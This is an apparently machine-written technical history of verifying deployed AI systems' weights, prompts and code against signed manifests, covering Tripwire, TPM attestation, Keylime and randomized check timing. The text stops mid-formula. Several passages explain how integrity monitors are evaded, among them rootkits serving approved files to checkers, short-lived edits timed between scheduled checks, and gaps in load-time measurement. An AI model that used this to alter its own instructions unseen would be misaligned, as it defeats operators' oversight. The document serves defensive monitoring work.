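# Checking deployed AI systems against signed file manifests at random times

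## How a monitor compares deployed files with a signed manifest

File integrity checking is a computer security method for finding out whether the files on a machine are still the ones that somebody approved. A list called the manifest records a hash for each approved file, which is a short value computed from the file's content. A program called the monitor computes the hash of each file on the machine, called the host, and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If the two differ, the file has changed. In *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, Kim and Spafford (1993) describe an early example, a checker for Unix computers. They released it in November 1992 after repeated break-ins in which administrators had struggled to find all the back doors the intruders left.

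The same method works for an AI system, because on disk it is also a set of files. A company may test a chatbot or a coding agent for weeks before approving it, and then run it on hundreds of machines. The test results apply only to the files that were tested. If an intruder or a hurried engineer later edits the standing instructions that the model receives, users get a system that nobody tested. A monitor can find the edit by comparing the files with the signed manifest again. If it does this at times that nobody on the host can predict, it has some chance of finding even an edit that its author plans to undo within the hour.

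### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any practical size into a value of fixed length. Manifests often use SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). The function pads the file, divides it into 512-bit blocks and starts from a fixed 256-bit value. It then mixes each block into that value in turn, in 64 steps. The value after the last block is the hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The three letters "abc" give a hash that begins ba7816bf, and a 100-gigabyte file gives a hash of the same length. Flipping one bit anywhere in a file changes, on average, half the bits of its hash.

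There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so many files must share each hash. The method works because nobody can find files that share one. According to NIST, a secure hash function makes it computationally infeasible to find a message that fits a given hash, or to find any two different messages with the same hash. An intruder who wants to alter an approved file unnoticed has to do the first. Kim and Spafford say that doing this by trial and error takes 2^(n−1) attempts on average for a hash of n bits. For SHA-256 that is 2^255 attempts, which would take a billion machines, each trying a billion files a second, about 10^51 years.

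Finding any two files with the same hash takes far fewer attempts, roughly 2^128, or about ten trillion years on the same machines. This matters when an attacker writes both files, submits the harmless one for approval and keeps the harmful one for later. Attacks of this kind, called collision attacks, have broken some older hash functions. As of 2026, the best published collision attack on SHA-256 works on a version reduced to 37 of the 64 steps.

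### Signatures and manifests

A hash can show that a file is unchanged, but anyone can compute one, so an intruder who can edit the manifest can replace the original hashes with those of the altered files. A digital signature makes such edits detectable. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the corresponding public key. The check fails if even one digit of the manifest has changed since signing. Because the manifest contains a hash of each file's contents, one signature on this small text file protects every file it lists, however large. A signed manifest records the approved state of the files, which is called the baseline.

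The signer could also sign every file separately. The main objection, from Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), is that users can then mix and match signed files. For example, last year's tokenizer and this year's weights might each have a valid signature even though nobody tested them together. Signing the whole list lets the signer approve a specific combination of files.

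Signatures are currently the less certain half of this arrangement. On 2 December 2026, US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were theirs (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, 2026). The public statements do not describe what the two companies found. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, understands that there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, and digital signatures are public-key methods. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate-authority keys of one common type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027, though Google has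 not linked this decision to the discoveries.

This is directly relevant to manifest signing. The open-source project Sigstore publishes a widely used tool for signing model files, and the sample commands in its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), generate a P-256 key. Anyone who could work out a P-256 private key from its public key could sign their own manifest, and it would pass verification. Operators can prepare by planning a move to NIST's post-quantum signature standards, which the two companies say their findings do not affect. They can also have the monitor keep a copy of each manifest it accepts, so that it can detect a second, different manifest for the same release even if the signature is valid.

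### What an AI deployment consists of

The largest files hold the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* includes a catalogue entry for a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The tokenizer, a file stored alongside the weights, maps text to the numbered word fragments the model operates on. A chat template arranges the turns of a conversation into the single string the model reads, and a system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which go before every conversation.

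The model runs alongside ordinary software. Serving code receives requests, runs the model and returns the answers. It uses libraries, often hundreds of packages that other people wrote. Configuration files set options such as which tools the model may call and whether a filter inspects its output. Many operators pack the code, its libraries and parts of an operating system into a container image, so that every machine starts from an identical copy. Registries already identify each container image by a hash, so a manifest can list the whole image by that single hash.

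A system prompt may take up only two kilobytes, but deleting one sentence from it can change how the model treats every user, even when the 131 gigabytes of weights are unchanged. The signing format that NVIDIA uses for its catalogue covers weights, configuration files and tokenizers as one unit. The serving code usually comes from somewhere else, and the system prompt may too, so an operator who wants to check the whole deployment has to add them to the manifest or sign a separate manifest for them.

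### The check in order

The monitor first fetches the manifest from storage that the host cannot write to. Kim and Spafford warn that an intruder who can change the stored list "can subvert the entire integrity checking scheme", and they recommend keeping it on read-only media. Signing the manifest makes read-only storage a little less important, because an altered manifest fails verification wherever it is stored. The monitor's public key then needs the same protection, because an intruder who can replace it with their own can sign a new manifest that the monitor will accept.

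Next the monitor verifies the signature and confirms who made it. A stranger's signature can be valid, so the operator has to decide in advance which signers to accept. The Sigstore tool has no default setting for the accepted signer. The command in IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of the company's Granite models, specifies the expected signer's exact address. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, advises deciding whether to trust the signer before validating the signature, because a validly signed claim can still be false.

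This step can also fail without raising an alarm. Sigstore's *Releases*, the project's change log, records that the command-line program in an early version reported success and exited with a success code even when verification had failed. A monitor that checked only the exit code would have missed every failure. An operator can guard against such faults by occasionally giving the monitor a manifest with one wrong digit and confirming that it raises an alarm.

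A correct signature from the right person is not enough, because an old manifest's signature remains valid. If last year's release had a weaker output filter, someone could restore its files along with its manifest, and every hash would match. The Update Framework's *Security*, a page from an open-source project on safe software updates, calls this a rollback attack, and the project's rule is never to accept files older than those already seen. The signer can support that rule by including a version number in the manifest's signed text. The monitor stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses anything lower. An operator with a good reason to return to the older release signs a new manifest that lists the older files under a higher version number.

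An attacker can withhold the new manifest and keep presenting the current one, which The Update Framework calls an indefinite freeze attack. The version number never goes down, so only an expiry date in the signed text reveals the attack. Someone who briefly gains the signing key could also issue a manifest with a very high version number, such as four billion, and the monitor would then reject every genuine successor until an administrator reset it. Programmers have also made mistakes when implementing these rules. Enginsight's *CVE-2022-29173* describes a flaw in go-tuf, a Go implementation of The Update Framework, that caused it to disregard previously trusted records and let attackers install older software than the client already knew about.

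Once the monitor has an acceptable manifest, it must list the files on the host by walking through the directories, not by looking up the files named in the manifest. It has to exclude some files, since logs change every second, and Kim and Spafford point out that important changes are easy to miss in a report full of harmless ones. But someone could hide a file in an excluded directory, so the safest directories to exclude are those from which the host never runs code or reads settings. IBM's command skips the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its records, and the Sigstore tool has an option to ignore every file that is present but not in the manifest. That option is convenient for someone who stores notes beside a downloaded model, but in a monitor it would disable a large part of the check.

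The monitor then reads each file in full and hashes it. Reading 131 gigabytes of weights from a disk that delivers two gigabytes a second takes a little over a minute.

In the last step, the monitor compares the set of file paths in the manifest, M, with the set of paths present on the host, P.

- Missing files are those in M and not in P.
- Unexpected files are those in P and not in M.
- Changed files are those in both sets whose two hashes differ.

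A renamed file appears twice, as a missing file and as an unexpected one with the same hash. The monitor's report should name the affected files. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user signs a small Granite model, verifies it, deletes config.json and verifies it again. The tool prints only "Signature mismatch", although the signature was valid and the problem was a missing file. A later release added the details. Tripwire's designers built it to report changes but never repair them, and left the response to the administrator.

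### An example with four files

Suppose an approved deployment consists of four files in one directory. After approval, somebody edits config.json to raise the limit on tool calls the model may make without a human's consent from 5 to 9, and adds a new file, logging.py. The table shows what a full check finds, with invented hashes cut to eight digits.

| File | Hash in manifest | Hash on host | Result |
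|---|---|---|---|
| serve.py | 5d0c91e2 | 5d0c91e2 | match |
| config.json | a81f3b67 | 0e94c2d5 | changed |
| tokenizer.json | c37720fa | c37720fa | match |
| weights.safetensors | 19be64d8 | 19be64d8 | match |
| logging.py | none | 7b52ea03 | unexpected |

The edit to config.json replaces one character with another, so the file's length stays the same, and an intruder with administrator rights can reset its modification date. A check of sizes and dates would then miss the edit. The hash still changes because two bits of the content are different.

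The added file is the more dangerous of the two changes. When serve.py imports the standard library module "logging", Python looks first in the directory that holds serve.py, so it finds the new logging.py and runs that instead. The intruder's code now runs inside the service, even though serve.py still has its approved hash.

A simpler check that only hashed the files listed in the manifest would miss logging.py, which is not listed. The Unix command sha256sum works this way when given a list of hashes. On this host, it would report only config.json as changed. The administrator would restore the 5, run the command again, see four matches and conclude that the problem was fixed, while logging.py kept running.

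### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets a monitor test one part of a very large file without reading all of it. The tree is built by hashing the file in blocks and then hashing the hashes. For a file of eight blocks, the monitor computes a hash for each block, h1 to h8. It joins h1 and h2 and hashes the pair to get h12, does the same with the other pairs, and repeats the process on the new hashes until only one, the root, is left.

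```
                   root
            /               \
        h1234               h5678
       /     \             /     \
     h12     h34         h56     h78
    /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The signed manifest needs to contain only the root. To test the third block, the monitor reads that block and computes h3. It also needs h4, h12 and h5678. From h3 and h4 it computes h34, from h12 and h34 it gets h1234, and from h1234 and h5678 it gets a root to compare with the signed one. The monitor has read one block out of eight, plus three hashes of 32 bytes each. Those three hashes may come from the host itself, even if an intruder controls it, because finding false values that still lead to the signed root is as hard as breaking the hash function. (Real designs label blocks and inner hashes differently before hashing them, so that nobody can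 pass one off as the other.)

The saving grows with the size of the file. A 100-gigabyte file in one-megabyte blocks has 100,000 blocks, and testing one of them takes 17 extra hashes, or 544 bytes. If the monitor keeps the whole approved tree, it can also locate a change. It compares the two halves of the new tree with the approved ones, then repeats the comparison within the half that differs. In the eight-block file, it finds an altered block after three such comparisons.

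However, a match for the third block is no evidence about the other seven. If an intruder has altered one of the eight blocks and the monitor tests one at random, the monitor misses the change seven times out of eight.

### Checking before and after loading

When an AI service starts, the host copies the code and weights from disk into memory, then works mostly from memory. A check that runs before this copying can prevent the service from starting. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an early version of such a check for Kubernetes, a system that starts and restarts software across a group of machines. When Kubernetes creates a workload that the operator has labeled, the check inserts a small program that runs first and verifies the model's signature and file hashes. The service starts only if verification succeeds.

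The gate checks a workload only when Kubernetes creates it, so a service that runs for six weeks without a restart gets one check. Adding the label to a running workload triggers no check until Kubernetes next creates it, and a workload without the label gets none. If another program can write to the same storage between the check and the loading, the host may load content that the gate did not check, so the storage should be read-only by the time the check ends.

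A later check covers those six weeks, but it can only report changes that have already been made. By the time the monitor finds the altered config.json, the service may have restarted with the new value and answered thousands of requests. If an intruder changes the weights on disk while the old ones are still in memory, however, the alarm can reach an administrator before the next restart puts the change into effect. The two kinds of check suit different moments. The Open Source Security Foundation, the industry body behind the OMS format, recommends verifying a model at every use, including when someone uploads it to a public model collection, chooses it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for another model. Repeated checks on a running service go beyond the uses it lists.

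This procedure later developed in response to four questions: who reads the files, when they are read, who signed the baseline, and what the list leaves out. If an intruder controls the host, a program running there can report the approved hashes regardless of what is on the disk. A monitor misses a change that lasts twenty minutes unless it checks during that time. The person who signed the baseline may have approved a bad file or lost the key. A system prompt that the service fetches from a database does not appear in a directory listing, so every file can pass the check while the model works from instructions that nobody approved.

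## 1992–2010: file checkers, and the problem of who does the checking

Tripwire, the file checker that Kim and Spafford released in 1992, ran on the machine whose files it checked. It needed no extra hardware, but it relied on the host's operating system to read the files, so an intruder who took over the operating system could interfere with the check. In 2004, two research groups presented ways of moving part of the job to separate hardware. One used a plug-in card that read the host's memory, and the other used a small security chip that recorded what the host had loaded.

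### Tripwire's configuration and database

Kim and Spafford wrote Tripwire in two months at Purdue University. The program reads a configuration file, tw.config, which lists the files and directories to watch, and a database of each file's expected hashes and attributes. On every run, Tripwire scans the disk, builds a new database and reports where it differs from the old one. The old database served as an unsigned manifest.

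A Unix file has attributes besides its content, such as its owner, its permissions, its size and the times it was last read or changed. Some of these change constantly for harmless reasons, so each entry in tw.config has a selection mask, a code that sets which changes Tripwire should report. For a file that should never change, the standard mask ignores only the time of last access. For a log that keeps growing, Tripwire ignores the hash and the timestamps and accepts an increase in size, but it still reports a log that has become shorter, which may reveal that an intruder deleted lines to hide a visit.

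Tripwire's administrator sets a mask for each file, and so decides in advance what normal behavior is for that file. On a machine that runs a chatbot, for example, the conversation log should grow every minute, while the system prompt should stay the same until the next release. Kim and Spafford rejected the alternative of reporting everything and filtering the results afterwards, because general rules that remove the noise and keep the interesting events are hard to write.

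Tripwire could store up to ten hashes for each file. It came with seven hash functions and used two by default, MD5 and Snefru, which both give 128-bit hashes. It offered a choice partly for speed, so that an administrator could compare a quick 32-bit checksum every hour and the slower hashes once a day. Keeping two strong hashes also made tampering harder to hide, because an intruder who found a way to fool one function would still have to fool the other with the same file.

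The quick checksums gave little protection against a deliberate attack. On a workstation of the time, Kim and Spafford needed 0.42 seconds to alter the Unix login program and adjust it until its 16-bit checksum matched the original's. They put the time for a 32-bit checksum at four hours. They also hashed 254,686 ordinary files to see how often two would produce the same value by chance. The standard 16-bit Unix checksum produced 24,375 collisions, a 32-bit checksum produced 5, and the three 128-bit functions produced none.

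They then tried to forge a Snefru hash, using 130 workstations for several weeks. The machines computed 17 million hashes, compared them with ten thousand stored ones and found no match. Even with ten thousand targets, a blind search of that size had less than one chance in 10^27 of succeeding against a sound 128-bit function, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether a cleverer method exists.

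The database had no signature, so its storage was its only protection, and Kim and Spafford wanted it kept on read-only media. They did not encrypt it, because somebody would have had to type in a key before every nightly run and the list contained nothing that would help an intruder. The database was vulnerable when the administrator replaced it after a legitimate change, since an intruder on the machine could substitute another version. The documentation therefore advised installing a new database in single-user mode, with everybody else shut out of the machine.

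### What administrators reported

By early 1994 thousands of sites were running Tripwire. Kim and Spafford (1994) collected users' reports in *Experiences with Tripwire*. In at least seven cases the program had alerted administrators to intruders, and in at least two of these the intruders had replaced many system programs and libraries with their own versions.

Most alarms came from changes made by colleagues, which dozens of sites reported. Administrators described finding hundreds of altered programs, then learning that someone else with full access had updated them without telling anyone. Many sites came to value Tripwire as a way to enforce their own rules about announcing changes. One administrator used it to discover a failing disk. The system log had also recorded the fault, but the administrator seldom read that log and checked the Tripwire report every day.

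Users also wanted an easier way to update the baseline, because in the first test versions an administrator who changed one file had to regenerate the whole database. Kim and Spafford resisted adding partial updates for several months, fearing that convenience would make people careless about where they kept the database. They eventually added an interactive update, which prompts the administrator about each changed file, and it became one of the program's most popular features. Their fear was still reasonable, since an administrator who has to answer two hundred prompts after a routine upgrade may well approve an intruder's file among them.

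The baseline could also be bad from the start. Kim and Spafford advised building it from a fresh installation, but most administrators picked a machine they believed to be clean. At one site, that machine turned out to be the first the intruders had attacked. A baseline built from it would have included the intruders' files, so no later comparison would have flagged them. Kim and Spafford proposed that software vendors ship a database of hashes with each product, which is close to what the signers of model files now do.

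It is hard to tell from these reports how well Tripwire worked. When break-ins increased sharply across the internet in early 1994, Spafford asked publicly whether any had occurred at a site running Tripwire, and no administrator reported a case. He and Kim thought the most likely explanation was that people who install such a program are unusually careful in other ways too. They also considered that some sites might have built their databases after the break-in and still did not know about it. The seven detections show that the method can work, but they don't give a detection rate, because an administrator whose checker misses an intruder has nothing to report.

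Two large sites ran the full check every hour, and each run was still going when the next began. Other administrators tried to hide when Tripwire ran. One of them had the system's scheduler start it through a chain of three scripts. Kim and Spafford doubted this was necessary, and suggested that openly advertising the program might scare intruders away.

### MD5, SHA-1 and the limits of a stronger hash

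Tripwire's default hash functions later proved weak. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three other cryptographers in China announced pairs of different messages with the same MD5 hash. In February 2017 researchers at Google and at CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two PDF files that look different but have the same SHA-1 hash. They needed about 2^63 hash computations, compared with about 2^80 for a brute-force search.

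Both results are collisions, in which the attacker constructs both files. An intruder who wants to replace a file already in the baseline needs a second preimage, a different file with the same hash, which is harder to find. In 2009, two Japanese cryptographers published an attack on MD5 that can find an input for a given hash in about 2^123 steps, compared with 2^128 for blind search. The attack is still far too slow to use.

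So the results of 2004 and 2017 did not help someone who broke into a machine after its administrator had built the baseline. They did help a dishonest supplier, who could get a harmless file approved and later replace it with a harmful one that had the same hash. The makers of Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that made its code appear to come from Microsoft.

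Also in 2004, the French cryptographer Antoine Joux showed that storing two 128-bit hashes for each file gives much less protection than storing one good 256-bit hash, if both 128-bit functions process the file block by block in the usual way. Finding two files that match on both hashes takes roughly 2^70 steps, compared with 2^128 for a good 256-bit function.

A manifest that uses SHA-256 avoids this problem but not the others. The stronger hash does not help if the baseline came from a compromised machine, the administrator excluded the wrong directory, or the program computing the hash receives data that differs from what is on the disk.

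### How often standards require a comparison

Kim and Spafford recommended regular checks, for example once a day. Current standards require less frequent checks or don't specify a frequency. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that handle card payments. Requirement 11.5.2 of version 4.0.1 calls for a mechanism that compares critical files at least once a week and alerts staff to unauthorized changes, additions and deletions.

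Control SI-7 in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, requires organizations to use tools that detect unauthorized changes to software, firmware and information. It does not specify how often to check. Under an enhancement, SI-7(1), the organization chooses whether to check at startup, after particular events or at a frequency it sets itself, so an agency that checks every hour and one that checks every quarter could both comply.

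With a weekly check, a lasting change made at a random moment goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average. A busy AI service can answer millions of requests in that time. If an intruder restores the original file before the check, the comparison won't detect the change.

### A compromised kernel

A program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file and return its contents. Nadim, Lee and Akopian (2023), in *Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling*, describe how intruders exploit this dependence. The kernel keeps a table with the address of the routine that handles each kind of request. A rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence, can replace an address in that table so that requests to read a file go to the intruder's code.

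That code can pass the approved version of a file to the checker while the machine runs an altered one. The checker then hashes the approved version instead of the file in use. Its report will be false even if its copy of the manifest is accurate, the signature is valid and the hash function is sound.

The designers of Tripwire had seen part of this danger, so they made the program self-contained. It did not depend on Unix tools such as diff, which an intruder might have replaced, but it still relied on the machine's own kernel. According to Nadim and colleagues, the earliest rootkits disguised themselves as system programs on the disk, where file checkers found them easily. Later ones moved into memory, partly to avoid those checkers.

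An administrator can avoid relying on a compromised kernel by shutting the machine down and starting it from a trusted disk. Tripwire, running on a clean kernel, then reads the real files. Restarting interrupts the service and erases whatever was only in memory, including evidence of an intruder who never wrote to the disk. Few operators would do this every day to a machine that takes several minutes to load a large model.

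If the host is a virtual machine, the monitor can run in the software layer beneath it and read its disk and memory without going through its kernel. Nadim and colleagues report that this approach gained popularity because methods that run on the host are vulnerable to rootkits. It still requires trusting the software that runs the virtual machines and the people who control that software, who work for another company if the machines are rented.

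### Copilot

In 2004, Nick Petroni and three colleagues at the University of Maryland presented Copilot, a monitor that ran on a plug-in card with its own processor and memory rather than as software on the host. Such cards can read the host's main memory directly, a feature meant to let network and disk controllers move data without occupying the main processor. Copilot used it to read the kernel's memory without going through the kernel.

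The Copilot card first hashed the parts of the kernel that should stay the same while the machine runs, mainly its code and the tables of addresses that rootkits often alter. It then rehashed them every 30 seconds and compared the results. It sent alarms to a separate computer over its own connection, so an intruder on the host could not intercept them. Petroni and his colleagues tested Copilot against twelve real rootkits. It detected each one within 30 seconds of installation, and the checks slowed the host by less than 1 percent.

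This answered the objection for the memory that Copilot checked, but much of the kernel's memory, such as the list of running programs, changes constantly and has no single correct hash. A rootkit can hide a program by removing its entry from that list, without changing the kernel's code. Nadim and colleagues call this technique direct kernel object manipulation. The card also could not read the processor's internal registers, some of which determine where the processor looks for its tables. An intruder could leave the original table for the card to read and point the processor to a different one.

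Hardware between the card and the host's memory can also give the card false data. In 2007 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed on some AMD machines that software on the host could change how the chipset routed a card's requests, so that the card and the processor read different contents at the same memory address. A separate card is much harder to fool than a program on the host, but it still relies on some of the host's hardware, and software on the host can configure part of that hardware.

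Cost is another obstacle. Nadim and colleagues judge that external hardware performs well but is expensive. Somebody has to buy a card for every machine, install it and configure it with the memory locations of the kernel's parts, which can change with each kernel update.

### Recording files as the host loads them

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip now present in most servers and laptops. Unlike Copilot, it stores values that the host's software sends to it and does not read the host's memory or files. It is built so that the software cannot withdraw those values later. In 2004 Reiner Sailer and colleagues at IBM used the chip as the basis for the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which became part of the Linux kernel in 2009. IMA hashes a file before the host runs it, then logs the hash and sends it to the TPM.

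The kernel still computes the file hashes, but other software now measures the kernel first. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRA-TLS* that the host's startup software hashes each component before handing control to it. The firmware measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the kernel. By the time the kernel starts to measure files, the TPM already holds a record of which kernel it is. If an intruder replaced the kernel on the disk, the wrong hash would be in the TPM before the bad kernel could interfere. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so the verifier has to trust it.

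The TPM keeps these values in 24 platform configuration registers, numbered 0 to 23. Software cannot write a chosen value into the registers that record startup and loaded files. It can only extend them, which means that the chip computes

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is the hash function, "old" is the register's present value and the two bars mean that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. IMA normally uses register 10. For each file, the measurement is a hash of the log entry, which contains the file's path and the file's own hash. When the machine restarts, the register goes back to zero.

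Suppose that the host loads three files after starting: a driver, the Python interpreter and a library that runs the model. If their measurements are m1, m2 and m3, the register goes through these values:

- r1 = H(0 || m1)
- r2 = H(r1 || m2)
- r3 = H(r2 || m3)

The final value depends on all three files and on their order. This is easy to check if we replace the real hash function with a toy rule. The new value is the remainder when 31 × old value + measurement is divided by 97, and the measurements of the approved files are 12, 45 and 80.

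| What the host loads | After file 1 | After file 2 | After file 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved files in the usual order | 12 | 29 | 9 |
| Altered interpreter (46 instead of 45) | 12 | 30 | 40 |
| Approved files, interpreter before driver | 45 | 49 | 47 |

An intruder who has loaded the altered interpreter now wants the register to show 9 again. With the toy function, the intruder can easily do this by extending the register once more with a measurement of 30, since 31 × 40 + 30 = 1270, which leaves a remainder of 9. With SHA-256, the intruder would have to find an input that produces one particular 256-bit value, which is as hard as finding a file that matches a given hash. The record of the altered interpreter therefore stays in the register until the machine restarts.

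The third row shows why the verifier needs the log as well as the register. A modern machine starts many programs at once, in an order that varies between startups, so the register has no single correct final value. A verifier with only the register could not distinguish an attack from a slightly different startup.

### The challenge and the signed report

The host has to send this record to a verifier, a monitor running on another machine, in a form that an intruder cannot fake. This procedure is called remote attestation.

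1. The verifier sends the host a new random number and a list of the registers it wants to see.
2. The TPM signs the random number together with the current values of those registers. It uses a private key designed never to leave the chip.
3. The host returns this signed report, known as a quote, along with IMA's log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the quote contains the number it has just sent.
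5. It applies the extend formula to the log entries in order, and confirms that the result equals the signed value of the register.
6. It compares the hash of each file in the log with its list of approved hashes.

The log comes from the host and is unsigned, so an intruder may have tampered with it. The fifth step exposes such tampering. If somebody deletes the entry for the altered interpreter, or replaces 46 with 45, the log no longer produces the value that the TPM signed.

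Without the random number, an intruder could save a quote from before the break-in and send it in response to each of the verifier's requests. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, includes such a number in every request to prevent this, according to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023).

Even with a new number, the host can forward the request to a different machine. An intruder might keep one clean computer with a genuine TPM and use it to answer for the compromised one. The verifier therefore has to match each chip to its host. Sasaki and colleagues describe how each TPM contains a permanent key that its manufacturer can certify. When a host joins a Keylime system, a component called the registrar uses this key to confirm that the key signing the quotes belongs to the same chip. The operator still has to make sure that the chip is in the right machine.

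### What the record leaves out

IMA records a file when the host loads it. Once the program's code and data are in memory, an intruder may be able to change them by exploiting a fault in the running program. No new file loads, so the log gains no entry and the next quote does not reveal the change. An intruder who takes over the kernel in this way can also stop IMA from measuring anything more. The TPM protects the entries it already has, but it cannot detect that new ones have stopped arriving.

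Systems built on IMA often exclude this case by assumption. *PRA-TLS* proposes a way to attest an ordinary program that calls code in a protected area of the processor. Sasaki and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot modify the Linux kernel after the machine has started, and they exclude attacks on the trusted software itself. By contrast, Pendergrass and McGill (2013) note that a malicious operating system can subvert even an application proved to be free of exploitable faults. Their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University worked with the US National Security Agency to develop a technique that re-examines running software at intervals. Like Copilot, it checks the software's state in memory, which a load-time record does not capture.

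Another gap comes from the rules that select which files IMA measures. The standard rules cover programs, libraries, kernel modules and files that the administrator's account reads. A model server usually runs under an ordinary account, as good security practice recommends, so IMA does not record the weights or the configuration file that the server opens. Unless the operator adds a rule for them, a quote can prove that the host loaded the approved Python interpreter but not which model the interpreter then read.

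Scripts raise a similar problem. In a 2025 message to the developers of IMA, Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, pointed out that the log can record a script or only the interpreter that runs it, depending on how someone starts the script. The kernel handles a script opened by an interpreter much like any other data. Recording every file that any program reads would solve this, but Wang expected it to slow the system unbearably. Most AI serving code is in Python, so the problem matters more for an AI service than for a traditional server built from compiled programs.

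Wang also observed that IMA normally records an unchanged file only once between restarts. The log therefore shows that the host loaded a program at least once, but not how often the program ran, or whether the old version ran again after the administrator installed a newer one to fix a security fault.

IMA also ignores most file attributes. *SDB:Ima evm*, a guide for openSUSE Linux, explains that IMA deals with a file's content and that a companion called EVM protects its metadata. Tripwire handled both in one database. A changed file does not appear in IMA's log until the host loads it, while a file checker can find it before it does any harm. An operator who wants to know both what is on the disk and what the host has loaded needs both methods.

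### Keylime in continuous use

Keylime combines these parts into a system that an operator can run across many machines. An agent on each host collects quotes and logs. A verifier elsewhere requests them repeatedly and compares the file hashes with a policy, which in its simplest form is a list of approved hashes. According to Keylime's documentation, the verifier marks the host as failed if a hash does not match. The policy does the same job as the manifest, but it lists what the host may load rather than what should be on the disk.

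*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports a test on rented physical servers in which Keylime detected a violation in under one second. Keylime then revoked the key that the compromised server used to communicate with the others. About three seconds after the process began, the server had lost its connections to the rest of the system.

IBM uses Keylime in its commercial cloud, though for a narrower purpose. Peters and Almasi (2021) explain that it checks the firmware and operating system components that start IBM's machines. Each machine must pass before it may run any customer's work, and the challenges continue during normal operation. Startup components are few and change rarely, so their approved hashes are easier to maintain than those of every program on a busy server.

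Extending continuous checks to ordinary files brings back a problem that Tripwire's users had in the 1990s. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021) explain in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* that when an update replaces approved files with newer legitimate ones, the verifier lacks the new hashes and raises so many false alarms that the monitoring becomes unreliable.

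Margie Ruffin and colleagues at the University of Illinois and IBM Research examined the problem in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (IEEE, 2025), a case study of Keylime. According to Sasaki and colleagues' summary, the experiments showed that unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail on machines that nobody had attacked. Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let an attacker evade IMA. They reduced these problems by generating the policy dynamically, so that the list of approved hashes keeps up with changes to the software.

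A false alarm does more damage when the response is automatic. Suppose 300 machines install the same library update overnight while the policy still lists the old version. Each machine fails its next check once it has loaded the new library. If the operator has configured Keylime to cut off failed machines, this routine update could take down the whole service within seconds. Turning off the automatic response avoids such outages, but a real intruder then stays connected until somebody reads the alarm. The practical remedy is to publish the new hashes before any machine installs the new files, so whoever maintains the list has to be part of every release.

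In *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck (2026) reviewed 110 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They observe that "zero trust" systems, which decide each access request partly by the device's condition, still make limited use of hardware-based attestation, although it gives stronger assurance than a device's own unsupported report.

A load-time record has a large advantage over a file comparison because it keeps evidence of programs that have since been deleted. If an intruder runs a program for ten seconds and then deletes it, IMA's entry for that program remains until the next restart, and any quote before then will reveal it. Tripwire and Copilot could find only what was on the disk or in memory when they read it. An intruder who knew that Copilot read the kernel every 30 seconds had almost 30 seconds to work after each reading.

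## 2010–2017: why check times were made random, and the odds of detection

If checks follow a fixed schedule, someone who knows it can alter a file after one check and restore it before the next. This is called a short-lived change. Suppose a monitor compares an AI service's files with the manifest every hour, on the hour. An intruder who wants the chatbot to follow a different system prompt for ten minutes can replace the prompt file at 10:05 and restore the original at 10:15. Every hash will match at 11:00, and the intruder can repeat the change every hour for as long as the schedule stays the same.

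Keeping the schedule of regular checks secret gives little protection, because software on the host can learn the period between them. Wang, Sun and Stavrou showed this in 2012 in *A Dependability Analysis of Hardware-Assisted Polling Integrity Checking Systems*. They advised checking at random intervals with a short minimum, and raising an alert whenever a check is missed.

More frequent checks would give an intruder less time to act between them, but they take up disk time. Reading 131 gigabytes of weights every hour keeps the disk busy about 2 percent of the time, and reading them every two minutes keeps it busy more than half the time. Random timing removes the period when an intruder can count on not being checked, without adding any checks.

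### The chance of catching a short-lived change

Let T be the average time between checks and d the time a file stays altered. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a check takes no time and finds any file altered at that moment. In the examples below, T is 60 minutes and d is 10 minutes.

Checks on a fixed schedule run every T minutes, and an intruder's change lasts d minutes, where d is shorter than T. If the intruder doesn't know when the checks happen, the chance of detection is d/T. With hourly checks, a ten-minute change overlaps the 11:00 check if it begins between 10:50 and 11:00, which is 10 of the 60 minutes in which it could begin, or 16.7 percent. If the intruder knows when the last check was, the chance is zero.

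Now suppose the monitor decides minute by minute, with one chance in 60 of checking in each minute. The chance that ten minutes pass without a check is (59/60)^10, or 84.5 percent, so the chance of detection is 15.5 percent. If the monitor decides every second instead, with one chance in 3,600, the result is almost the same. As the steps get shorter, the chance of detection approaches

1 − e^(−d/T)

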